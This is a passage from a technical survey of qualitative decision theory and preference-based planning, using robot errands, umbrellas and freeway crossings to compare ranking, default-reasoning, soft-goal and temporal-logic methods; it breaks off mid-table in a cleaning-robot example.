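An agent with a ranking can suspend goals without extra machinery, because the ranking stays the same when circumstances change. If part B turns up, the robot removes "B is missing" from the fixed facts and derives its goals again, and delivering both parts returns to the top. This works only if the robot keeps checking its fixed facts. If it treats the planner's 3 PM report as permanently true, it has in effect deleted the goal.

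Some goals that are out of reach now will be reachable later. Boutilier's model mainly concerns single decisions and has no explicit representation of time, so the robot can distinguish "not now" from "never" only if the basic statements mention times. With separate statements for delivery by 5 PM and by 6 PM, it can give up on the earlier deadline and still aim for the later one. Khan and Lespérance define goals as conditions on whole futures, and count a goal as impossible only if it fails in every future that the agent considers possible. An agent that can't enrol this year can therefore keep the goal of getting a PhD at some point, but a single bankruptcy rules out the goal of always being rich.

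Deriving goals afresh at every step can make an agent fickle. Khan and Lespérance's agent gives up her goal of being happy when she goes bankrupt, although she has neither achieved it nor found it impossible. They contrast her with the agents in Bratman's theory of intention, who don't always reconsider their options, because reasoning takes effort. They acknowledge that their own agent may waste resources by constantly reconsidering, and would like a version that reconsiders only under specific conditions.

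With a ranking, one such condition could be that the agent reconsiders when the fixed facts change, and switches only if a strictly better level has come within reach. This also deals with a problem that Khan and Lespérance find in an earlier account by Shapiro and Brewka. In that account, an agent may resolve a conflict between equally important goals one way before an action and another way after it, even though the action made neither goal impossible. A delivery robot with two equally good fallbacks could set off for part C, turn back for part D, and deliver neither. If it switches only for a strict improvement, it will carry on to C.

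An agent can still fall back too early or too late. A robot that leaves with A as soon as it fails to find B loses the chance to deliver both, and one that searches too long fails to deliver even A. If searching has no downside except the risk of missing the deadline, the ranking is enough to determine when to fall back. The robot should try for the better outcome until the last moment it can still achieve the fallback. If the trip to location L takes 20 minutes, it should look for B until 4:40 and then leave with A. It will deliver A on time either way, and will deliver both if it finds B before then.

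But searching usually has a downside. It may drain the battery the robot needs for the trip, so each extra minute improves the chance of finding B but also increases the risk of failing to deliver A. The robot then has to decide how much risk to A to accept for a chance of finding B, and it can't work that out from the order of the levels.

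## Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

When an action can turn out in several ways, a robot may need to know how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, as well as how they rank them. Suppose Anna and Ben both rank coffee above tea and tea above no drink. The robot can bring tea for certain, or it can try a coffee machine that works half the time and bring nothing if the machine is broken.

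Anna values coffee, tea and nothing at 10, 9 and 0. Trying the machine is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to her on average, which is less than tea, so the robot should bring her tea. Ben values the same outcomes at 10, 2 and 0. The machine is also worth 5 to him on average, but tea is worth only 2, so the robot should try the machine. Anna and Ben have the same ranking and face the same odds, so a rule that uses only rankings and odds will make the same choice for both, and that choice will be wrong for one of them.

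Some risky choices don't depend on how far apart the outcomes are in value. If the robot can always fall back on tea, anybody who prefers coffee is better off with a machine that works 60% of the time than one that works 50% of the time. More generally, the order of the outcomes is enough to decide between two actions when one is at least as likely as the other to reach each level or better. Order isn't enough to decide between sure tea and the machine that might break down, because tea is more likely to avoid the worst outcome and the machine is more likely to produce the best one.

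### What expected utility adds and what it costs

The calculation for Anna and Ben used expected utility, with values taken from their answers about gambles. On a scale where coffee is worth 10 and nothing is worth 0, tea is worth 9 to Anna if she would give up a guaranteed tea only for a chance of coffee greater than 90%. Ben would switch for any chance greater than 20%, so tea is worth 2 to him. These values reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as her taste in drinks, so someone who hates getting nothing will give tea a high value even if she doesn't much like it.

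The robot also needs a probability for each result of each action. Boutilier mentions the common criticism that people may be unsure of their answers to such questions, but he expects that a robot can often decide adequately without precise numbers.

Rough numbers are enough to decide whether the delivery robot should keep running down its battery to look for part B. Suppose that delivering both parts is worth 10, delivering nothing is worth 0, and delivering A alone is worth some unknown amount a. If the robot leaves now, it will certainly deliver A. If it searches for ten more minutes, it has a 20% chance of delivering both, a 5% chance of a flat battery and no delivery, and a 75% chance of delivering A alone. Searching is then worth 2 + 0.75a, which is more than a whenever a is below 8. The owner can therefore decide without giving a value for a, by saying whether she would rather have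 A for certain or an 80% chance of both parts and otherwise nothing. Someone still has to estimate the 20% chance of delivering both parts and the 5% chance of a flat battery.

### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

Boutilier looks for a method that needs neither kind of number. He adds a second ranking of the same possible worlds, from most normal to most surprising, which meets the same two conditions as the ranking by desirability. A default such as "if it is cloudy, it rains" holds when it rains in all of the most normal cloudy worlds. This is the definition of a conditional preference with "most normal" in place of "best".

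The robot uses the normality ranking first and the preference ranking second. It starts with the facts it knows and adds everything true in all the most normal worlds where those facts hold. It then treats these expectations as certain and consults the user's preferences, holding fixed whatever it cannot influence.

In his example, the user ranks the outcomes of taking or leaving an umbrella as follows:

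| Level | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | It stays dry and she has no umbrella. |
| 1 | It rains and she has her umbrella. |
| 2 | It stays dry and she has her umbrella. |
| 3 | It rains and she has no umbrella. |

Suppose the robot knows only that it is cloudy. It first applies the default that clouds bring rain and concludes that it will rain. Rain rules out level 0, so the robot brings the umbrella and aims for level 1. If it consulted her preferences without first applying the default, it would leave the umbrella at home, because in the best cloudy world it doesn't rain. If the robot learns that the rain will hold off despite the clouds, the default no longer applies and it leaves the umbrella behind.

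The robot can also infer a default from an expected preference. If it knows that a user likes to drive in the rain, and that "I want my umbrella if it's raining" refers to the rainy days she expects, it can conclude that she normally doesn't get to drive when it rains.

Boutilier compares the order of these steps to a practice in control engineering, where a controller first estimates the state of a system and then acts as if the estimate were correct. Separating the two steps keeps the method simple and means nobody has to weigh a small chance of a bad outcome against a large chance of a good one, but some decisions depend entirely on that comparison.

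### Running across the freeway

Boutilier illustrates the problem with a pedestrian who can run across a freeway or use a crosswalk and arrive five minutes later. People who run across normally reach the other side safely. An agent that accepts this as a default treats its safe arrival as certain and runs, because it prefers to arrive earlier. It doesn't weigh the possibility of being hit by a car because it discarded that possibility before consulting its preferences.

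The agent makes a mistake even though both rankings are correct. Arriving early is better than arriving late, and accidents are abnormal. If the worst that could happen were wet shoes, neither ranking would change and the agent would be right to run.

Boutilier derives two bounds on how much the method can lose, which depends on three numbers. Suppose the levels of the ranking have utilities u₀, u₁, …, uₙ, from best to worst. Let Δ = u₀ − uₙ be the full range of utilities, δ the smallest gap between neighbouring levels, and ε the highest probability that the agent's default conclusions are wrong. Suppose also that the method selects an action that reaches level i if the defaults hold.

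1. If the defaults fail, the action may lead to the worst level. Its expected utility is therefore at least (1 − ε)uᵢ + εuₙ.
2. No other action can do better than level i if the defaults hold, though one might reach the best level if they fail. The expected utility of any alternative is at most (1 − ε)uᵢ + εu₀.
3. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the agent loses at most ε(u₀ − uₙ), or εΔ.

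The other bound concerns actions that the method rejects. If the defaults hold, a rejected action reaches a level below i, so it is worth at most uᵢ − δ. Its expected utility is then at most (1 − ε)(uᵢ − δ) + εu₀, which exceeds that of the selected action by no more than εΔ − (1 − ε)δ. A rejected action therefore cannot be better as long as

δ(1 − ε) ≥ εΔ, or equivalently ε ≤ δ / (δ + Δ).

Suppose the four umbrella outcomes are worth 10, 8, 6 and 0. The smallest gap is 2 and the range is 10, so the method is safe if the defaults fail no more than one time in six. This estimate is cautious because it assumes the selected action could lead to the worst outcome in the same cases where a rejected one would have led to the best. Here, taking the umbrella because of the clouds is the better choice until the chance of a dry day passes two in three.

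In the freeway example, suppose an early arrival is worth 100, an arrival five minutes later 99, and an accident −10,000. The gap is 1 and the range is 10,100, so the defaults may fail at most once in 10,101 times. This bound is close to exact here, because if the crosswalk carries no risk, running is better only when the chance of an accident is below 1 in 10,100. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, running has an expected utility of 89.9 and the crosswalk 99, although most people would call something that works 999 times out of 1,000 normal.

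Making the ranking coarser doesn't solve the problem. If the user thinks a five-minute difference is too small to matter, she can rank the two safe arrivals equally. The agent then has no reason to run, but it has no reason to use the crosswalk either, because it still assumes that both ways of crossing are safe.

Boutilier replies that people usually consider the consequences when they state a default. A user who was thinking about accidents would be unlikely to tell her robot that running across freeways is safe. This is a fair point about a default stated for one purpose, but a robot will use it for others. For example, it is sensible to assume that a parcel left in the lobby will still be there an hour later if it contains a newspaper, but reckless if it contains a passport, because losing a passport is much worse.

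The bounds also require all the default conclusions to be true at once. Twenty independent assumptions that are each 99% reliable have an 82% chance of all being true, so a robot that relies on many defaults may have a much larger ε than its designer would guess from any one of them.

### An umbrella in unknown weather

Sometimes the robot has no default to apply. Suppose that it knows nothing about the weather and that neither rain nor a dry day would be abnormal. Its choice now leads to one of two levels:

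| Choice | If it stays dry | If it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | level 0 | level 3 |
| Take the umbrella | level 2 | level 1 |

Boutilier adapts two rules from decision theory that work with levels alone. Under the optimistic rule, maximax, the robot compares the best possible result of each action. It leaves the umbrella, because level 0 is better than level 1. Under the cautious rule, maximin, it compares the worst possible results and takes the umbrella, because level 2 is better than level 3. In the example of the unreliable coffee machine, the robot goes to the machine under the optimistic rule and brings tea under the cautious one. Neither choice depends on whether the drink is for Anna or for Ben.

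A designer can build an optimistic robot without meaning to. When the robot derives complete-knowledge goals from the facts beyond its control, those goals describe the best worlds consistent with those facts. Boutilier proves that, when the facts leave something open, these are exactly the goals an optimist would adopt. In the umbrella case, the best remaining world is dry, so "no umbrella" becomes a goal even though the robot has no reason to expect a dry day.

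The optimistic rule is also easier to compute. The robot can settle the statements it controls one at a time, checking at each step that one of the best worlds is still possible, so 20 statements take 20 checks. Under the cautious rule, it may have to compare every combination of actions, and 20 statements have more than a million combinations. However, Boutilier shows that if any action guarantees one of the best available worlds, every action the cautious rule allows guarantees one too.

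The optimistic rule suits situations where a helpful partner controls the rest of the outcome, and the cautious rule suits those where an opponent does. The weather is neither a partner nor an opponent, and Boutilier suggests that even a cautious agent should take advantage of this by choosing, among actions with equally good worst results, one that could also turn out well. With the utilities of 10, 8, 6 and 0, taking the umbrella is better when the chance of rain is above one third. Neither rule takes the probability of rain into account, so each gives the same answer at a 20% chance as at 60%.

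The cautious rule would not have saved the pedestrian, because it compares only outcomes consistent with the agent's expectations, and an agent that expects no cars does not consider an accident. Including every conceivable outcome would not work either. A robot can break down on any errand, so all its actions would have the same worst result and the rule could not choose between them.

### When to check the weather first

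A robot that can phone the weather office may be able to reduce its uncertainty before choosing. In Boutilier's account, an observation is worth making if at least one of its possible results would rule out the action the robot would otherwise take.

The cautious robot was going to take the umbrella, but it can safely leave it at home if it learns that the weather will stay dry. News of rain would change the plan of the optimistic robot, which was going to leave the umbrella behind. Neither robot can be sure that the call will change its plan, because one of the two possible answers confirms what it already intended to do.

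Two observations can be useful together even when neither is useful alone. Suppose the user walks to work in the morning and back in the evening, and the cautious robot can ask about the weather for each walk. If it learns only that one walk will be dry, it still takes the umbrella, since it may rain during the other. If it learns that both will be dry, it leaves the umbrella behind. A robot that evaluated each question separately would decide that neither was worth asking.

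Using only a ranking of outcomes, the robot can compare two questions by the worst case each would leave possible after a favorable answer. It cannot tell whether a question is worth asking, because that depends on how much the answer would improve the outcome. With utilities, the robot can calculate this. If the chance of rain is 50%, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7 and leaving it has an expected utility of 5. A robot that knows the weather in advance will get 10 on dry days and 8 on wet ones, for an average of 9. A reliable forecast therefore adds 2 to the expected utility of taking the umbrella, and the robot should get the forecast unless the delay lowers the user's utility by more than that.

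### Likelihood and value on one scale

In *From conditional oughts to qualitative decision theory*, Judea Pearl takes the accident into account without exact probabilities. He gives each world two whole numbers. The first is a degree of surprise, which is 0 for a serious possibility and rises by 1 each time the world becomes less likely by some very large factor. The second is a utility rank, which is 0 for a bearable outcome, +1 for a very desirable one and −1 for a very undesirable one. It moves 1 further from 0 each time the stakes grow by the same factor.

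Because both scales use the same factor, the agent can combine them by subtraction. Take a factor of 100 as an illustration. An accident with rank −2 is about as bad as losing 10,000, and a surprise of 1 means a chance of about 1 in 100. The risk is then comparable to a certain loss of 100, which is rank −1. To rate an action, the agent does this for all its possible outcomes:

- n⁺ is the highest value of (rank − surprise) among the good outcomes, or 0 if none is positive.
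- n⁻ is the highest value of (size of rank − surprise) among the bad outcomes, or 0 if none is positive.
- The rating is n⁺ − n⁻, unless the two are equal and above 0, in which case it is "ambiguous".

On the freeway, saving five minutes has rank 0, so running gets a rating of −1 and the crosswalk gets 0, and the agent walks to the crosswalk. If an accident were so rare that its surprise was 2, both options would get 0 and the scheme would not favor either.

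Pearl also uses the umbrella example. Rain on a cloudy day has a surprise of 0, and being caught in it without an umbrella has rank −1. Leaving the umbrella to chance therefore rates −1 and taking it rates 0, so one ought to take it. Unlike Boutilier's robot, this agent only has to consider rain a serious possibility, not expect it. The same calculation also implies that someone outside on a cloudy day without an umbrella ought to stop the rain. Pearl calls this advice useless and notes that a model of what the agent can control has to exclude it.

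An action is ambiguous when it could lead to either a great success or a disaster and the two carry equal weight. Pearl suggests treating such an action as bad, since advice like "you ought to invest in something safer" is often meant to help people avoid such gambles. He accepts that other attitudes are legitimate.

The scheme requires more from the user, who has to judge, for example, that an accident is two steps worse than a delay, where the steps are the same size as those on the scale of surprise. Boutilier argues that a method requiring such judgments is not truly qualitative. The scheme also rounds probabilities coarsely. If coffee has rank +1 and no coffee has rank 0, a coffee machine that works half the time gets the same rating as one that almost always works, because success is a serious possibility with both.

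Sek-Wah Tan and Pearl tried an approach between the two positions. According to Boutilier, they followed him in handling defaults first and preferences second. Their *Qualitative Decision Theory* then allows for surprising worlds if these are extremely desirable or undesirable, as the freeway example requires.

### Putting the most important goal first

In *Arguing for Decisions*, Bonet and Geffner (1996) avoid the common scale. Users list goals in order of importance, mark each as something to achieve or avoid, and describe each relevant circumstance as likely, plausible or unlikely. For each goal, an action scores +1 if it is likely to have the desired effect, −1 if it is likely to have the opposite effect, and 0 if it could go either way. The agent compares actions on the most important goal first and considers less important goals only to break ties.

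In one example, someone wants to fetch a newspaper and it might rain. Getting the newspaper matters most, staying dry comes next, and not carrying an umbrella comes last.

| Action | Get the newspaper | Stay dry | Carry nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go without an umbrella | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Go with an umbrella | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Stay at home | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Staying at home loses on the first goal. Of the two remaining actions, going with an umbrella wins on the second goal, so the third doesn't matter. If rain becomes unlikely, both actions score +1 for staying dry, and going without an umbrella wins because it leaves the hands free. The user can see the reason for each choice in the table, and the agent can compute the choice quickly. Bonet and Geffner designed the model for everyday decisions that people find easy to explain, and they do not offer it as a substitute for decision theory.

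The model distinguishes a nearly certain coffee from a merely possible one, which Pearl's scheme could not do. But it handles the freeway example no better than Boutilier's method. The agent runs across if a car in the way is unlikely, but if one is plausible, it will not run no matter how many minutes running would save.

Bonet and Geffner give a worse case of their own, in which a patient will die without treatment, but the only treatment has unpleasant side effects and probably won't work. The model treats unlikely success as impossible, so the patient appears to die either way, and the agent recommends doing nothing to spare him the side effects. They call this preference unreasonable. As a partial remedy, the agent can detect such cases, though not resolve them, by testing how its decision would change with slightly different inputs. If "unlikely to work" became "plausibly works", the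 deciding goal would jump from avoiding side effects to avoiding death, and a jump that large is a sign that someone should review the decision.

### Why purely ordinal rules run into trouble

All of these difficulties could be due to the particular methods. Fargier and Perny distinguish two ways of avoiding a common scale for likelihood and value. One is to compare actions only in the most plausible circumstances, as Boutilier does. The other also considers less plausible circumstances, and the agent prefers one action to another if it is more likely to turn out better than worse. This seems reasonable and requires only an order of outcomes and an order of likelihoods, but it can lead to circular preferences.

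Suppose a robot can take one of three routes and there are roadworks in one of three places, each equally likely:

| Route | Roadworks in the north | Roadworks in the centre | Roadworks in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| High street | early | late | on time |
| Canal path | on time | early | late |
| Ring road | late | on time | early |

The high street beats the canal path in two of the three cases, when the roadworks are in the north or the south. The canal path beats the ring road in two cases, and the ring road beats the high street in two. The robot's preferences therefore form a cycle, so it has no best route. The three routes have the same expected utility, since each has the same chance of an early, punctual or late arrival. The same kind of cycle can arise when three voters choose between three candidates by majority.

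The robot can avoid the circle only in the unusual case where roadworks in the north are more likely than roadworks in the centre and the south combined. It prefers the high street to the canal path and the canal path to the ring road, so transitivity requires it to prefer the high street to the ring road. But the high street is better than the ring road only when the roadworks are in the north. The circle remains with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% remove it, but the robot then compares the high street and the ring road by the 60% case alone, however badly the other 40% might turn out.

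In *Qualitative decision theory: from Savage's axioms to nonmonotonic reasoning* (2002), Didier Dubois, Hélène Fargier, Henri Prade and Patrice Perny asked how much of Leonard Savage's axiomatic theory of rational choice still holds without numbers or a common scale. Many of the axioms do, but the resulting approach conflicts with ordinary probability. Dubois, Fargier and Perny then showed in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* that a purely ordinal decision rule can take only one form. If its strict preferences are transitive, the likelihoods must follow the logic of defaults, in which several less plausible possibilities together never outweigh a more plausible one.

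Boutilier's ranking by normality has this property too. He lets the most normal worlds decide, and a cleverer ordinal rule could not correct this, because any rule that keeps likelihood and value on separate ordinal scales and avoids circular preferences will have something like the freeway problem or leave many choices undecided. Dubois and Fargier, in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, find that the available qualitative rules either fail to compare many actions, take too many risks because they consider only the most plausible circumstances, or use a scale of values too coarse to separate the options. Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues, in *Decision, Non-monotonic reasoning, possibilistic logic*, judge the approach without a common scale "ineffective for practical decision".

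Plausibility and value can share a scale without Pearl's large steps. In *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin give axioms for rules that work like a median rather than an average, including graded versions of the cautious and optimistic rules. In the cautious version, a bad outcome counts only as far as it is plausible. Suppose plausibility and value both run from 0 to 5. Each outcome scores either its value or 5 minus its plausibility, whichever is higher, and an action's rating is the lowest score among its outcomes. If an accident has value 0 and plausibility 2, it scores 3, so running across the freeway rates 3. The crosswalk is certain to lead to an outcome of value 4, so it rates 4 and the agent uses it. If an accident were impossible, running would rate 5 and the agent would run. To use this rule, one must accept that an accident of plausibility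 2 is as bad a prospect as a certain outcome of value 3.

A user may find it easier to give an instruction than to supply numbers. Boutilier imagines a user who tells her robot to run across the street instead of using the crosswalk, to save three minutes when it fetches her coffee. The robot can infer that she thinks the risk is worth taking for three minutes and a hot drink, and therefore also worth taking when a courier deadline depends on it. But if she tells the robot to use the crosswalk when it fetches coffee, it still doesn't know what to do when the courier is waiting.

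## Planning for the best outcome that can be reached

In most of the examples so far, the robot has chosen between two or three actions with known results. A planner has to combine actions into a plan itself. If actions have predictable effects, an ordinary planner for yes-or-no goals can handle a ranking unchanged, because each level of the ranking can serve as a goal in turn.

### One level at a time

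The procedure is a simpler version of Boutilier's loop between choosing goals and planning for them. The agent first runs the planner to find a plan that ends at level 0. If the planner shows that none exists, the agent runs it again for level 1 or better, then level 2 or better, and so on until it finds a plan.

When part B is missing, the delivery robot's request for level 0 fails, and its request for level 1 produces a plan to deliver A alone. The procedure always finds the best reachable level, because a plan with predictable effects leads to exactly one world and the agent has already ruled out every better level.

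In the worst case, the agent makes one request per level. Failed requests usually take the most computation, because a planner can stop as soon as it finds a plan, but to show that none exists it has to rule out every state the agent could reach. Asking for a level "or better" reduces the number of requests. With 64 levels, the agent can first ask for level 31 or better and then continue with whichever half contains the best reachable level, so it needs only six requests.

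An agent with a deadline may prefer to work upwards. It finds any plan, then looks for one with a strictly better result, and repeats this until no improvement exists or time runs out. Once it has a first plan, it has something to carry out whenever it stops, whereas an agent that works downwards may still have no plan at the deadline.

Siler and Cox, in *Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences*, use a solver that improves its answers step by step in this way. They consider agents such as a planetary rover without enough fuel to visit all its sites. Driving to one site changes how much fuel the rover needs to reach the others, so the planner has to choose the goals and the route together.

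A user only has to tell the planner which goals matter more than others, and may leave some pairs unordered. Plan A is better than plan B if A achieves everything B does and more, or if every goal that only B achieves is less important than some goal that only A achieves. Suppose a rock sample matters more than a photograph, and a photograph more than a soil reading. A plan that collects only the rock sample then beats one that delivers both the photograph and the reading. If the user has not compared the rock sample with the other two goals, neither plan beats the other. The planner then returns both, and the agent can ask the user to choose.

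### Turning preferences into costs

Planning researchers more often express preferences as numbers. A soft goal is a condition that a plan should achieve if possible but may miss with a penalty. Gerevini and Long, in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added soft goals to PDDL, the standard language for describing problems in planning competitions. They acknowledge that a user could order her preferences without numbers, but they chose a simple numerical scheme in which each preference has a weight and the planner minimises the total weight of the preferences its plan violates. If three preferences have weights of 10, 5 and 1, a plan that violates those weighted 10 and 1 scores 11. A plan that violates those weighted 5 and 1 scores 6, so it is better.

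As with counting broken rules, the total depends on how the user groups her wishes. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, three tourists who miss Paris count as one violation if the user writes one preference for the whole group, and as three if she writes a separate preference for each tourist.

A planner does not need special machinery for soft goals. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, convert them into ordinary goals and action costs. They measure the utility of a plan by the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. For each soft goal, they add a required goal that the planner can meet in either of two ways once the real plan has ended:

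- It can "collect" the soft goal at no cost, if the soft goal is true.
- It can "forgo" the soft goal at a cost equal to the soft goal's value, if the soft goal is false.

Suppose delivering part A is worth 10 and delivering part B is worth 6, while fetching A costs 3 and fetching B costs 8.

| Delivered | Utility of the original plan | Cost of the converted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 16 − 11 = 5 | 11 |
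| Part A only | 10 − 3 = 7 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Part B only | 6 − 8 = −2 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 + 6 = 16 |

The two numbers in each row add up to 16, the total value of the soft goals. The sum equals the total value for any plan, because the conversion adds to a plan's cost the value of exactly those soft goals it doesn't achieve. The converted plan with the lowest cost is therefore always the one with the highest utility, which here delivers only A.

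Keyder and Geffner tested the conversion on problems from the International Planning Competition. Among planners that guarantee the best plan, the top soft-goal planner had solved 71 of 180 problems in the 2008 competition, while a planner that handles only action costs solved 78 of the converted versions. Among planners without that guarantee, a cost-only planner produced the best plan or tied for it in 97 of 110 problems (the paper's results table gives 97, but its text gives 98), compared with 34 for the best soft-goal planner.

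Soft goals and rankings can lead to different behaviour. In the table, the robot could deliver both parts but leaves B behind because delivering it isn't worth the effort of fetching it. An agent that goes through the ranking level by level would deliver both no matter how much effort it took, unless the basic statements cover things like fuel and time.

Giving each goal its own weight also cannot represent every ranking. Laura preferred milk and cereal together to nothing, nothing to milk alone, and milk alone to cereal alone. Milk and cereal would each need a negative value, since each alone is worse than nothing, but their sum would have to be positive, which is impossible. Keyder and Geffner's method solves this by also accepting values for combinations and penalties for things to avoid. With −1 for milk, −2 for cereal and an extra 10 for having both, the breakfasts are worth 7 for both,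 0 for nothing, −1 for milk alone and −2 for cereal alone, which matches Laura's ranking.

The same extension can encode any ranking. For four levels, the designer creates three soft goals, "level 0", "level 1 or better" and "level 2 or better", and values each at 100. Outcomes at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 are then worth 300, 200, 100 and 0. If every plan worth considering takes less than 100 units of effort, saving effort can never make up for a worse level, so a single search can find the plan that reaches the best reachable level with the least effort.

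### How large the rewards must be

Many learning agents use a model of their environment to predict the total reward from each possible course of action over a fixed number of steps. The agent takes the first action of the course with the highest total, then plans again. Designers often give the goal an arbitrarily large reward, such as 9,999, and hope that it is large enough.

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-based Planning Agents*, look for conditions that guarantee the right choice. They assume that actions have predictable effects and that the agent's model predicts rewards correctly. When several ranked goals are within reach in J steps, the agent should go to the best of them. It may also discount later rewards, which means multiplying a reward received at step t by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. For any two goals, their condition is

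γᴶ · r(better) > J · γᴶ · r(worse).

The factor J is needed because an agent that stays at the worse goal can collect that goal's reward at every step. The discount appears on both sides and cancels, so the better goal's reward only has to be more than J times the worse goal's.

This condition is enough without discounting (γ = 1), but it can fail with discounting. Suppose γ = 0.5 and J = 3, and the worse goal has a reward of 1 and the better goal 3.5, which satisfies the condition. If the agent can reach the worse goal at step 1 but the better one only at step 3, the better goal is worth 0.125 × 3.5 = 0.44 and a single visit to the worse one is worth 0.5, so the agent goes to the worse goal.

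The mistake is to discount all the rewards at the worse goal as if they arrived at step J. If the agent reaches that goal at step 1 and stays, it collects γ + γ² + … + γᴶ times the reward. Assuming that other states give no reward, the better goal is guaranteed to win if

r(better) / r(worse) > 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᴶ⁻¹.

The table shows how large this ratio has to be.

| Steps (J) | No discounting (γ = 1) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
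|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.8 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 65.0 | 1,048,575 |

The ratio applies between each goal and the next, so the rewards grow quickly with the number of goals. Even without discounting, five ranked goals and 20 steps require rewards such as 1, 21, 421, 8,421 and 168,421.

If the agent receives a reward only once, on arrival, and does not discount, the rewards only have to rank the outcomes in the right order. But then arriving at step 20 is as good as arriving at step 1, so an agent that replans after every step can keep putting off its arrival.

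Large ratios do no harm when actions have predictable effects. When the effects are uncertain, the ratios determine which gambles the agent takes. An agent that values the best goal at 21 times the second best will give up a guaranteed second best for any chance of the best above 4.8%. The designer chose the number 21 to keep the agent from lingering at the wrong goal, and the user never said that she would accept such a gamble.

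### Goals about the course of events

Users often care about what happens along the way as well as the final state. A delivery robot that breaks a vase and glues it together again may leave the room as it found it, but its owner would rather it had not broken the vase. We can rank such outcomes by treating each possible world as a whole course of events.

Temporal logic provides a precise way to describe them. It adds a few operators to ordinary statements:

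- "Next p" means that p is true at the next step.
- "Eventually p" means that p is true now or at some later step.
- "Always p" means that p is true now and at every later step.
- "p until q" means that q becomes true at some point and p stays true up to then.

The operators can be combined. "Eventually groceries, and after that eventually fuel" requires two stops in a fixed order, while "eventually groceries, and eventually fuel" allows either order. PDDL3 has similar operators, including "within" for deadlines and "at most once". Gerevini and Long can use these to require that nothing is ever on top of a fragile block, or to ask that no truck visits a destination more than once.

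The robot's location doesn't show whether the robot has already bought the groceries, so the planner translates the formula into a finite automaton, the kind of machine that Rahmani and Fu's program learned from comparisons. For "groceries, then fuel, then bakery", the automaton has four states, one for each number of stops completed. The planner searches through pairs of a location and an automaton state, and it has a valid plan when it reaches a pair whose automaton state means "finished". This makes the search larger, since four automaton states make four copies of the map.

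### Relaxing an errand in New York

Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A∗-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, use this technique for robots that may be unable to complete a task as stated. In their example, a robot has to collect bread and ice cream from a supermarket. The user lists acceptable changes and gives each a penalty:

- getting the bread from a local bakery: 5
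- getting the ice cream from the nearest shop: 7
- leaving out the ice cream: 12

The planner builds an automaton that covers the original task and every permitted change, and puts each change's penalty on the corresponding transitions. It then looks for the route with the lowest total of distance and penalties. A setting called λ multiplies the penalties, so a higher λ makes the robot travel further to avoid a change.

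Kamale and colleagues intend the robot to change the task only when necessary, but minimising their total does not ensure this. If the supermarket is 20 units away and has bread, and a bakery is 2 units away, then with λ = 1 the total is 20 for the supermarket and 2 + 5 = 7 for the bakery, so the robot goes to the bakery although it could have done what the user asked. With λ = 10, the bakery's total is 52 and the robot goes to the supermarket. To make the penalties work like a ranking, the designer has to set λ high enough that the smallest difference in penalty outweighs any difference in distance.

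The search algorithm is a version of A∗, which always extends the route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route it finds has the lowest possible cost. Kamale and colleagues estimate the remaining cost by multiplying the distance to "finished" in the automaton by a scaling factor that they choose by experiment. This estimate is quick to compute because it ignores the map, but it can be too high, so the planner may not return the lowest-cost route.

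They first tested the planner on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where the robot had to visit several places, some of them in a fixed order, and stay away from one place until it had visited another. In one pair of tests, places b and e were missing. The robot could replace b with k for a penalty of 3 or with j for a penalty of 5, and could skip e for a penalty of 2. On one layout of the grid, the planner found the best solution, visiting k and skipping e, in 92.6% less time than a search without an estimate. On another layout it took 91.8% less time but chose j, and the total for penalties and travel was 16 higher than necessary. The higher penalty accounted for 2 of those 16, and a longer route for the rest.

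The larger tests used a map of New York City's motorways with 378,040 locations and more than a million connections. The table shows the results for three errands with permitted changes. The short errand had stops for groceries, fuel and a bakery, in that order. The second offered a choice between two groups of stops, and the long one had seven kinds of stop and several rules about their order.

| Errand | Scaling factor | Time (seconds) | Total cost |
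|---|---|---|---|
| Short | none | 147 | 67,546 |
| Short | 27,000 | 114 | 67,546 |
| With a choice | none | 234 | 22,746 |
| With a choice | 500 | 68 | 22,767 |
| With a choice | 800 | 45 | 29,974 |
| Long | none | 2,957 | 78,199 |
| Long | 2,000 | 521 | 94,626 |
| Long | 5,000 | 270 | 94,626 |

The estimate saved a lot of time on the two harder errands, but on the long one it raised the cost by 21% at both settings. The paper's text still lists the factor of 2,000 among the settings that achieve the optimal cost. In a separate test on a 100-by-100 grid, the cost stayed within about 1.5 times the optimum for every scaling factor tried. Kamale and colleagues measured this on one task and leave a proof for future work.

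The New York results show that the planner is fast on a large map, but they are weak evidence that it follows the user's preferences. The penalties on that map were 3 and 5, λ was 1, and the route lengths were above 20,000. A difference of 2 between penalties could therefore affect the robot's choice only between routes of almost the same length.

### When the environment can respond

All these methods assume that a plan leads to one outcome. If other people can act while the robot works, a single strategy may lead to outcomes on several levels, and the robot can no longer just choose the highest level for which a plan exists.

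De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, give the example of a cleaning robot in a circular building. It can move freely between Offices A, B, C and D, but has to pass through secure gates to reach Labs I and II. The gates are open at first, and the building manager may close them at any time, which could lock the robot in a lab. The robot starts in Office A with a goal in three tiers, from easiest to hardest:

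1. Clean Office D.
2. Clean Office D and Lab II.
3. Clean Lab II first and Office D afterwards.

Whatever achieves a higher tier also achieves the tiers below it, so tier 3 corresponds to level 0 of a ranking. The robot has three obvious strategies:

| Strategy | If the gates stay open | If the manager closes them at a bad moment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Office D and stop | tier 1 | tier 1 |
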